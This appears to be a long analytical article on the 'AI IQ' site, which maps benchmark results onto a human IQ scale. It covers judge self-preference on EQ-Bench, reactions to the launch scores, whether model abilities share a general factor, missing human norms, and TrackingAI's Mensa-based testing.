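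None of those four judges was a Claude model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did test two, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the results depended heavily on the task. When judging whether code passed a set of tests, the two models were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to wave through a failure in their own code as in code from unrelated models. On medical conversations the ratio was 0.90 to 0.93, so there was no sign of self-preference, whereas GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100. (The medical yardstick was a majority vote of five models, one of them Sonnet 4.5, which would hide some of the bias.)

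Two of their other findings are less reassuring for EQ-Bench. Judges showed more self-preference on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. They also showed much more self-preference when choosing between two answers, as the EQ-Bench judge does, than when checking criteria one by one. The researchers left the Claude models out of this second comparison to save money.

Self-preference also varies widely among judges. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting these biases, reports a range from −38% to +90% on a single benchmark, so some models underrate themselves. A Claude judge can also rank a rival first. According to The Decoder, the two versions of Grok 4.1 took the top two places on EQ-Bench 3 in November 2025, though Grok's lead might have been larger under a different judge.

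Some deduction seems justified, but 200 points is at the high end of what the four experiments suggest, and 300 is above it. Deductions that large might be justified if Sonnet 3.7 is unusually partial when it judges emotional conversations, but none of the experiments tested that.

### What would settle the size

Shea could test this directly by having judge models from several other companies compare the same transcripts, then checking how far the Claude models fall relative to the others. EQ-Bench's software accepts almost any model as the judge. EQ-Bench estimates that judging for an Elo rating costs about $10–20 per model, so rating 50 models with three new judges would cost about $1,500 to $3,000, though prices vary between judges.

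Human ratings of a sample of transcripts would be better still, because AI judges from different companies may share preferences that people don't have. Shea could use those ratings to estimate the family bonus, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, and then subtract it.

Either test might also show that Anthropic models shouldn't all lose the same number of points. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of a related model's answers much better than the wording of other answers, and that accounting for this familiarity shrank the measured family effect by 61%. If familiarity is part of the cause, a recent Claude model that writes quite differently from Sonnet 3.7 would get a smaller boost than an older one but still lose the same 300 points. A rival company's model trained on Claude's writing might get a boost without losing any points.

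### Does it measure emotional intelligence?

*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* describes "ability emotional intelligence" as skill at recognising, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions. Psychologists measure it with tests that have better and worse answers, for example by describing a situation and asking what someone in it probably feels. People have taken these tests, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five of the tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the models scored above the human average.

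AI IQ uses none of these tests. Text Arena measures which answer people like better, on any subject. EQ-Bench 3 is closer to a test of emotional intelligence because its scenarios require reading people, but it has no answer key, and according to its documentation, it isn't meant to define "EQ" in absolute terms. A judge that only compares replies can miss a mistake they share. For example, xAI illustrated Grok 4.1's emotional skill with its reply to a user who wrote "I miss my cat so much it hurts". The reply is warm but assumes that the cat is gone for good, when the user might have been away on holiday. The previous version of Grok made the same assumption, so a judge comparing the two replies might choose the better one only by how comforting it was.

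People may not agree with AI judges about role-play, either. *RP-Bench*, a small community project, collected 2,013 votes on role-play by 20 models and compared the resulting ranking with those from several methods of AI judging. The correlations ran from −0.31 to −0.07, which is far from agreement, though with only 20 models it is hard to distinguish from no relation.

In *AttuneBench* (2026), by contrast, participants talk to a model about their own lives and record what they felt and how they judged the replies. Other models then have to infer those feelings and judgments from the conversation. As *Introducing AttuneBench* points out, only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted, so an AI judge's verdict is at best a stand-in. The benchmark had only 12 participants, but its results raise doubts about any single EQ score. AttuneBench's website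 reports that the ranking of models changes with the measure, and recommends looking at a model's separate results instead of relying on the composite.

Neither of AI IQ's two sources has human norms. Both leaderboards compare only AI models, and adding 500 points to every Elo score would leave every predicted win rate the same, so the data can't show where an average person would fall. On a normed scale, an EQ of 132 would put Opus 4.7 above about 98% of people, but here that comparison rests only on Shea's curves. To norm EQ-Bench 3, someone would have to give the same 45 scenarios to a representative sample of people and have the judge compare their replies with the models'. Even then, a judge that favours familiar wording might mark people down for not writing like an AI.

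## What the first scores showed and how people judged them

The top five models on AI IQ's launch chart came from three American companies and scored within about seven points of each other. The table gives the estimates that VentureBeat reported in mid-May 2026 and shows where each score would rank among people.

| Model | Developer | Estimated IQ | People at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 136 | 1 in 122 |
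| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 132 | 1 in 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 131 | 1 in 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 131 | 1 in 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 129 | 1 in 38 |
| Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6, MiniMax-M2.7 | Chinese companies | 112–118 | 1 in 5 to 1 in 9 |
| GPT-oss-20b | OpenAI | 107 | 1 in 3 |

Accounts of the launch differ on the order just below GPT-5.5. In VentureBeat's figures, Opus 4.7 was second, a point ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Digital Today lists GPT-5.4 second, Gemini 3.1 Pro third, and Opus 4.7 fourth. Both could be right, since rounding or a newly added result could change the order of models this close together.

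A one-point gap is too small to rank models by, because changing one or two calibration curves could reverse it. GPT-5.5's lead of four or five points is less likely to be reversed this way.

VentureBeat emphasized how close the leading models' scores were and took this as a sign that the top companies were converging. Test ceilings may explain some of that closeness. If tests on which all the leaders had reached the maximum score made up 23% of the composite, a ten-point difference on the other tests would shrink to 7.7 points overall. The gaps are also larger than they look, since among people a score of 136 is about three times as rare as a score of 129.

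The Chinese models were at least 18 points behind GPT-5.5. Closing that gap would take a much larger change to the curves, so the chart is better evidence that there were two groups than for the order of the models within either one.

### From 75 to 135 in thirty months

Shea's timeline starts with GPT-4-turbo at about 75 in October 2023, and the leading models reach about 135 in early 2026, a gain of 60 points in 30 months. The same gain would take 200 years at the pace of the Flynn effect, the slow rise in people's raw IQ test scores.

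At a gain of two points a month, the Chinese models in May scored about what the leaders had scored 9 to 12 months earlier. GPT-oss-20b, a small open model and one of the cheapest on the site, scored 32 points higher than the 2023 leader.

AI models clearly improved a great deal over this period, but the starting score of 75 is much less reliable than the upward trend. As a human IQ, 75 would put GPT-4-turbo below 95% of people, yet the model could write working computer programs, which most people can't. Several of the twelve benchmarks did not exist in October 2023, so GPT-4-turbo's score may rest partly on estimates. Some of the tests are also so hard that an ordinary adult would get almost nothing right, so a score of zero on research-level mathematics doesn't show that a model is worse at mathematics than the average person.

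The size of the rise depends on that starting point. If GPT-4-turbo belonged at 95, the leaders gained 40 points instead of 60, or about 1.3 points a month. The chart would still slope steeply upwards, but extending the line to next year's models would give a quite different prediction.

Newer models have since overtaken those at the top of the launch chart. On June 9, four weeks after Shea announced the site, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, nearly five points ahead of GPT-5.5. By November 17, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the top four places on that index belonged to models that were not on Shea's launch chart: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

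### The case for one familiar scale

VentureBeat quotes ten posts about AI IQ from X (formerly Twitter). Three praise the site, six criticise or question it, and in one a user wonders what work AI leaves for people. The posts set out the main arguments on each side, but none reports a test of the method, and ten posts picked by a journalist can't show what most users thought.

Supporters say AI IQ is better than tables of percentages that mean nothing to most people, from tests that each company picked for itself. Thibaut Mélen, a technology commentator, posted that AI IQ was "super useful" because it made progress easier to follow than "another giant leaderboard table".

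Most people know that an IQ of 100 is average and 130 is high, so someone who has never heard of Terminal-Bench can look at Shea's charts and see which models lead, how far behind a cheaper one is, and how fast the top scores have risen. Visitors can also filter by company, as Digital Today describes. Choosing xAI shows only the Grok models, which makes it easy to compare one generation with the next.

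Some users also found that the scores matched their own experience. Brian Vellmure, a business strategist, posted that the chart "anecdotally tracks with personal experience". A user called ovsky wrote that it confirmed Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as "an absolute workhorse" compared with Opus 4.5. Opus is Anthropic's more expensive line, so a buyer going by the names alone would probably have assumed that Opus 4.5 was the better model.

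This is weak evidence for the ranking. People who use two models every day can often tell which does better work, but they may have seen the same benchmark results that Shea used, so their impressions aren't fully independent of his scores. Nobody can tell from using a model whether its exact score is right, for example whether it should be 132 rather than 122.

VentureBeat narrowly sides with the supporters. It concedes that the method is partly opaque and that the IQ metaphor can mislead, but judges that having to compare dozens of incompatible tables is worse. That is a good argument for a single score but a weaker one for making it an IQ, because Artificial Analysis already gives each model a single score, on its Intelligence Index, without any reference to people. AI IQ adds familiarity, since most people already know that an IQ of 136 is high, while a newcomer has to look up whether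 60 on the Intelligence Index is good.

Shea claims less for the scale than his critics sometimes suggest. The site's documentation describes the scale as "not a claim of equivalence" and the method as "a living document".

The disclaimer about equivalence fits poorly with a chart that places models on the human bell curve. A scale from 0 to 1,000 would work just as well if readers weren't supposed to apply anything they know about human IQ. The scale is easy to understand because they do apply that knowledge, and the disclaimer doesn't specify how much of it they should apply. Debdoot Ghosh responded to the charts by posting, "Now a human's role is just to orchestrate?" He may have been joking, but the question is natural after seeing AI models placed above 99% of people.

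### The case against it

According to VentureBeat, the loudest objection centers on jaggedness. A model's abilities are jagged when it is strong on some hard tasks, such as graduate-level physics, but weak on tasks a child could manage. AI Deeply, an account that comments on AI, called the idea "nonsense", saying AI is "far too jagged" for it.

These critics worry that a composite score can hide large differences between models. A model that scores 130 in all four dimensions has a composite of 130, and so does one that scores 160, 150, 110 and 100. The two would behave very differently at work, but someone who saw only the composite would think they were equals.

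Zaya, another technology commentator, posted that GPT-5.5 had already maxed out MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, but still failed half the time on ClockBench, which tests whether models can read clocks. Neither was among the twelve benchmarks at launch, so GPT-5.5's trouble with clocks doesn't affect its score of 136. The objection is therefore partly to averaging and partly to leaving some weaknesses out of the average.

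The academic paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a more careful version of this argument. It questions the assumption that all intelligent beings fit on one line from less to more intelligent. It argues that an excellent result on something like an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere, and that failing an apparently obvious task doesn't by itself rule out outstanding general intelligence. On that view, neither the ClockBench results cited by critics nor the score of 136 cited by supporters settles how intelligent a model is.

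Other critics attacked how Shea made the scores. A user called Pressureangle complained of a "complete lack of transparency", arguing that the site never fully explains how he created or validated the calibration curves. "Complete" is an overstatement, because Shea names every benchmark and shows the shape of every curve. A patient reader could estimate values from the pictures and approximate a model's composite score.

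The complaint about validation is much stronger. If Shea published the exact formulas and raw data, other people could repeat his calculation, but they still wouldn't know why a given score on a physics benchmark should mean an IQ of 130 rather than 115. He would also have to explain what he based each curve on, ideally with results from people who had taken the same tests.

A user named haashim called the site "as useless as human IQ testing". This is the weakest of the objections. IQ tests leave out a great deal and have an ugly history, but people's scores do predict their exam results and, to a lesser extent, their performance at work. Similar evidence for AI IQ would greatly weaken many of the other objections. The main problem is that AI IQ uses the name of the human test but lacks the century of research that supports it.

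A deeper version of haashim's point is that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) makes this case about AI in general, without discussing Shea's site. It quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring accepted that this definition was narrow but thought that any rigorous discussion of the tests had to start there. A supporter of AI IQ could likewise say that the score measures only performance on Shea's chosen benchmarks. That claim would be easy to defend, but it would make the score sound much less impressive.

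Shubham Sharma, who writes about AI and technology, suggested giving the models an official test of the standard used by Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Sharma thought this would be the most accurate method and the easiest to compare with people. TrackingAI already does something similar with Mensa Norway's test, though VentureBeat points out that such tests cover only abstract pattern recognition, while AI IQ also includes coding, mathematics and academic knowledge. The proposal would replace Shea's judgment about where people belong on the scale with people's test results, but the test would be much narrower.

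Connor Forsyth's whole objection was "ARC AGI 3 disagrees", referring to the successor to the two ARC puzzle tests that count for a quarter of the launch score. VentureBeat took him to mean that newer tests may already be undermining the scores from older ones.

Digital Today reports a milder criticism that doesn't call for scrapping the site. On this view, people should treat the estimated IQ as a converted value for comparing benchmark results, not as a measure of the AI's own intelligence. Shea could accept almost all of that, since he makes much the same point in his disclaimer. The remaining disagreement is over whether readers will remember this point when they look at the bell curve.

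### Where the two sides part

None of the posts denies that AI models have improved quickly, and Shea doesn't claim that they have human minds. The dispute comes down to four questions:

1. Do a model's abilities rise together? If they mostly do, one number can summarise a model reasonably well. If they don't, the average hides the differences that a user most needs to know about.
2. Can a machine's score be read on a human scale? Supporters like the scale because everyone recognises it. Sharma's proposal assumes that a comparison with people needs a test that people have taken.
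3. Who decides how hard a test is, and what happens when models max it out? At present Shea decides, by drawing the curves and setting their ceilings, and he has to keep doing so as models improve.
4. Does the score help anyone choose a model? Mélen and Vellmure found the charts helpful. VentureBeat prefers them to the alternatives, but also thinks that the best model almost always depends on the task.

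## Do a model's abilities rise together?

A composite IQ of 130 is a good sign that a model can do mathematics only if models that are strong in one area are usually strong in the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes the correlations between abilities, not simply the number of them. The steep rise on Shea's timeline doesn't show that AI models' abilities are correlated, because every ability could improve while the ranking of the models still depended on which ability a tester measured.

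### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then running the analysis that psychologists run on people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was an early study of this kind. It used models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies of one another, and cut the list to 591. Each model had scores on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge.

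Models' scores on every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 40–50% for people. On these figures, models' abilities rise together more than people's do.

The choice of tests probably raised the correlations. Three of the twelve were bundles of factual questions that correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly one test counted three times, and none of the twelve involved spatial reasoning. Half of the tests also had more than 500 questions each, far more than a person could answer without tiring, which removes much of the random noise that weakens correlations among people. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests, so length isn't the whole explanation.

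Other researchers found a similar pattern with different models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyses 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning problems and describes earlier studies by Burnell and colleagues and by Ruan and colleagues. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models.

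| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 0.56 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | – | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |

"Shared variance" is only the part of the variance that a study's factors explain together, so those two percentages aren't comparable with the rest. Burnell and colleagues' 33% looks low partly because they split the shared variance among three correlated factors.

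Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. This may be the best evidence for using a single score, because a result in one field predicts results in other fields almost as well as in its own. Some of the individual correlations are unreliable, though, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included.

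### What size and release date do to the correlation

If a school gave the same arithmetic and vocabulary tests to all its pupils from age 5 to 15, the two sets of scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. The correlation would be much weaker among the 15-year-olds alone. IQ testers avoid this effect of age by comparing children of the same age, but most studies of AI models pool small models with large ones and old ones with new.

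Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to score higher on their general factor. It correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values set during training, which is the usual measure of a model's size. Kearns adjusted for size by predicting each model's score on each task from the model's size, then correlating the differences between the predicted and real scores. This lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and some correlations became slightly negative. When he included size in the factor analysis itself and allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, he found two factors of similar strength instead of one dominant factor, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

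That still leaves a moderate correlation, about as strong as the one among people. For AI IQ's purposes, the cause of the general factor isn't very important. If larger models are better at nearly everything, an average describes a model reasonably well whether the reason is size or something more like intelligence. The average is less useful for comparing models of similar size and age, which is what most people choosing between the latest models are doing.

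Epoch AI cautions that correlations are also higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates, because "models separated by years differ on almost any task". It gives the example of FrontierMath, which has high correlations even though current models differ on it.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's score on any test is its general level plus something particular to that test, and the particular part has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across models of all ages, the general level might have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between two tests is then

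20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94

Among the current leaders, the general level might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, which gives

3² / (3² + 5²) = 0.26

The sample is narrower in the second case, but the models are no more specialised than in the first. AI IQ's timeline covers a rise of 60 points, while the top five models on the launch chart were within about seven points of each other, so a correlation from the whole timeline would be a poor guide to those five. The published studies have a similar limitation. Half the models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the largest models have.

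### Mathematics against software

Epoch AI also calculates its index separately for mathematics and for software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with an overall score of 170.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got exactly that score, a record, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It scored 166 overall and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. A programmer choosing between them by the overall index would have picked GPT-6 Astra, despite its lower software score.

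These gaps are modest. Epoch AI calculates that the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the six points between Astra's mathematics and software scores equal about five months of progress, and Fable's three-point lead in software equals about two and a half. The uncertainty in the scores is not much smaller than these gaps. For several earlier leading models, the 90% interval extends between one and four points either side of the overall score. A score for a single field can rest on as few as two benchmarks, so it is probably less certain, and a three-point lead alone wouldn't prove much.

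But the same pattern has turned up repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better in software than their overall scores would predict, and worse in mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An analysis of many benchmarks at once, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large component and a much smaller second one. Models high on the second were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and apparently at mathematics. (It was only borderline significant, so it could be partly noise.)

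Astra's weakness in software also shows up on a test that Epoch AI had no part in. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. It ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called the model bad at software engineering.

Models with nearly equal overall scores can differ even more on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable. Neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

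### Abilities that the benchmarks leave out

A general factor can only describe abilities that somebody has tested. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to cover the full range. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. From a leading theory of human abilities, they took ten broad areas, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models:

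| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but 19 of the 30 extra points came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and three areas didn't improve. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it later, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections.

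This is compatible with the strong general factor in the earlier studies. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness if every model scores zero on the test for it. None of AI IQ's twelve launch benchmarks tested long-term memory, so a model could have a very high IQ on the site with no long-term memory.

The ten-area score also involves arbitrary choices. It gives hearing the same weight as reasoning, but someone who only types to a model may not care how well it handles audio, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

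They are also out of date. For mathematics and reasoning, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test that Connor Forsyth cited against AI IQ in May. Memory retrieval, which includes not making things up, has improved too. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. (The rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.)

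Learning from experience has been slower to improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models get better with practice, and the first results suggested that they struggle to. This suggests that the largest gap of 2025 remained in mid-2026, although the benchmark differs somewhat from the memory tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero, and the results predate GPT-6 Astra.

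Zaya's clock-reading example uses GPT-5.5's ClockBench result, so it is a fair criticism of that model's score of 136 but not evidence about newer models.

Haznitrama and colleagues documented a similar weakness in slightly older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one of their tests, the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that can't contain one. The models and 11 human volunteers could all consult a full record of their earlier moves. The volunteers averaged 0.98 out of 1, whereas several models scored almost zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text gave no new information about the state of the game.

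The same paper reports both a general factor that explains 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and a failure at work with pictures that most people find easy. That weakness may have shrunk since. OpenAI reports record results for GPT-6 Astra at operating a computer, which often means working from images of the screen.

### AI IQ's own evidence

As evidence that its dimensions belong together, AI IQ reports the R² between the composite IQ and each dimension. R², the square of the correlation, is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. A high value appears to show that the composite represents mathematics, programming and the other dimensions.

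The problem is that each dimension is part of the composite. Suppose the five dimensions were completely unrelated, like five separate dice rolls, and all had the same variance, *v*. The composite is their average, so its variance is *v*/5. A dimension's covariance with the composite (a measure of how far the two vary together) is also *v*/5, because the dimension supplies one fifth of the average and the other four contribute nothing. Therefore

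R² = (*v*/5)² / (*v* × *v*/5) = 1/5 = 0.2

Five uncorrelated dimensions would each have an R² of 0.2 with the average of all five. With four, the number AI IQ had at launch, the R² would be 0.25.

A better check is to correlate each dimension with the average of the other four. Psychologists do this routinely when they build tests, and call the result a corrected item-total correlation. If *r* is the correlation between any two dimensions, the two methods compare like this:

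- R² with the full composite = (1 + 4*r*) / 5
- R² with the average of the other four = 4*r*² / (1 + 3*r*)

| Correlation between dimensions | R² with the composite | R² with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The overlap matters most when the dimensions are weakly related. If a dimension had an R² of 0.4 with the composite, the other four dimensions would account for only 14% of its variation. When R² is 0.9 or higher, removing the overlap makes little difference, so a very high R² from AI IQ would be decent evidence that the dimensions rise together across the models on the chart.

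Shea's calibration curves can also change the result. Steeper curves spread a dimension's scores more widely, which gives it more influence over the composite. If one of five unrelated dimensions had a standard deviation of 20 points and the others 10, its R² with the composite would be 0.5, compared with 0.125 for each of the others. It would look like the most representative of the five only because of how Shea drew its curves.

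Correlating each dimension with the rest would remove the overlap but not the effect of release dates. To limit that effect, Shea would have to repeat the calculation on models released within a few months of each other. He would also need to leave out imputed scores, since an estimate taken from similar models may make a model look more consistent than it is. Neither check would require new testing, because AI IQ already has the dimension scores.

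### Two models with the same IQ

Here are two invented models with opposite strengths:

| Dimension | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid abstraction | 130 | 130 |
| Mathematical | 150 | 110 |
| Programmatic | 115 | 145 |
| Critical | 135 | 125 |
| Agentic | 120 | 140 |
| **Composite** | **130** | **130** |

Both sets of scores add up to 650, so the composites are identical. On the human scale, about 1 person in 2,300 would do as well as Model A in mathematics, and 1 in 4 would do as well as Model B. Model A would suit a mathematician better, while Model B would better suit a company that wants a model to repair its software unattended.

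When models tie like this, one that scores higher in one dimension must score lower in another, because their totals are equal. If the five dimensions have equal spread, the average correlation between two of them is −0.25 among tied models, however strong the general factor is across all models.

Real profiles are rarely as lopsided as these. Suppose each dimension has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, and its R² with the composite is 0.8. The composite then predicts a dimension score with a typical error of

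15 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 6.7 points

Model A's mathematics score is 20 points above its composite. That is three times the typical error, so a gap that wide would be very unusual. A gap of six or seven points would be ordinary, and first and fifth place on AI IQ's launch chart are about that far apart.

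## Can a machine's score be read on a human scale?

A person's IQ is a rank among people who took the same test. No representative sample of people has taken most of AI IQ's benchmarks, so nobody knows what share of adults would match GPT-5.5 on them.

For the hardest tests, even a proper sample wouldn't help much. If 2,000 randomly chosen adults tried FrontierMath Tier 4, nearly all of them would score zero, so a model that solved one problem would beat almost everyone, as would a model that solved them all. The sample could place both models above the level reached by roughly 1 adult in 2,000, an IQ of about 149, but it would give no basis for assigning them different IQs. Shea's curve for such a test has to assign different IQs to scores of 20% and 50%, even though almost no people score that high.

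### The people who have taken these tests

The two ARC tests come closest to what an IQ score requires, because ordinary people can do the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited more than 400 members of the public in San Diego, who averaged 60%. At least two of them solved each puzzle within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) reports that 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. The groups were not representative samples, but they were not made up of specialists either.

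The average human score gives one point on the curve that converts benchmark scores to IQ. If the San Diego volunteers resembled the wider population, their average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2 would correspond to an IQ of about 100. Cheap models had reached that score by August 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at four cents a task, according to ARC Prize figures in Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026).

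Placing any other score requires knowing how widely people's results vary. GPT-5.5's 85.0% is 25 percentage points above the human average. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, its implied IQ would be

100 + 15 × (25 / 15) = 125

With a standard deviation of 25 points, a score of 85% would correspond to an IQ of 115. For it to correspond to 136, the standard deviation would have to be only about 10 points.

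The other human results come from much less typical people. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, a set of science questions. For the full set, Thompson (2021), in *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a page updated until 2025, lists 65% for people with PhDs in the relevant field and 34% for other PhDs. For the Diamond questions, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put experts at about 70%. These figures can be used to check whether a model scores like a specialist, but not to rank it among adults in general. Most adults would presumably do little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The Diamond subset also exaggerates the difference between experts and non-experts, because the benchmark's creators picked its questions for separating the two groups.

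FrontierMath also has a human result, from a contest that Epoch AI held at MIT in 2025. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams, with internet access, and the average team solved 19% of the problems. AIME entrants are usually American school students who did well in an earlier round. In both contests, the average entrant is far better at math than the average person, but nobody has measured how much better. For SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, the main evidence that people can do the tasks is that somebody wrote each software fix and each question.

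These problems are common. Romero and colleagues cite a review of human baselines in AI testing that found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and results reported without margins of error.

### What a place on the bell curve asserts

Read literally, GPT-5.5's position on AI IQ's chart implies that about 1 in 122 people in a large representative sample would do as well overall on the same twelve benchmarks as the model did.

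That prediction is almost certainly wrong, and it probably understates the model's ability. GPT-5.5 solved 51.7% of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, while teams of strong mathematicians averaged 19% on a selection of FrontierMath problems. GPT-5.5 also repairs software and answers graduate-level science questions. A random group of 122 adults would be very unlikely to include anyone who could match it on all of these tasks.

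On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, 136 may flatter it. So the composite isn't an estimate of the model's rank among people in the ordinary sense.

Even if a model's rank on the human scale is correct, it may not predict what else the model can do. Researchers who followed children found that IQ scores at age 11 predict exam results at 16 fairly well, but nobody has shown that a model with an IQ of 136 on the site will do the things that people with an IQ of 136 usually do. A high rank also wouldn't show that the model solves problems the way people do, and Shea already rules out that interpretation in his disclaimer about equivalence.

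### TrackingAI starts with a human test

The American journalist Maxim Lott runs TrackingAI, a site that gives AI models a test made for people. His approach is close to what Shubham Sharma asked for when AI IQ launched. The public half of the site uses Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the test-taker chooses the missing shape from six options. The puzzles get progressively harder, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. Mensa Norway gives people a score between 85 and 145 and warns that the result is only an indication and does not replace a professional test.

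Lott first showed chatbots the pictures, and they failed. In February 2024, Google's Gemini Advanced answered the easiest puzzle by inventing equations such as "A+B=C", according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Lott noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. To separate reasoning errors from misread pictures, he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could draw it. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) contains his first results. With the descriptions, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85, the lowest score Mensa Norway awards.

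Many models did worse than that. Lott saw that each question was worth three IQ points in that range, so he extended the scale downwards at the same rate. In other words,

IQ = 85 + 3 × (correct answers − 13)

Someone guessing at random among six options would get 35/6, or 5.8, answers right. The formula converts that to 63.5, the figure Lott gives for guessing. NetEase reports that TrackingAI gives 151 for a perfect paper and 148 for one mistake, and the formula predicts both scores.

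By this formula, 33 correct answers give 145, Mensa Norway's maximum for people. A 34th or 35th correct answer therefore gives a model a score that no person can get on this test. NetEase calculates that about 1 person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151. That is right for a bell curve, but it isn't based on how many people solve all 35 puzzles.

TrackingAI now tests more than 30 models every week and averages each model's last seven runs. It gives some models the original pictures and others written descriptions of them.

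### A public test and a private one

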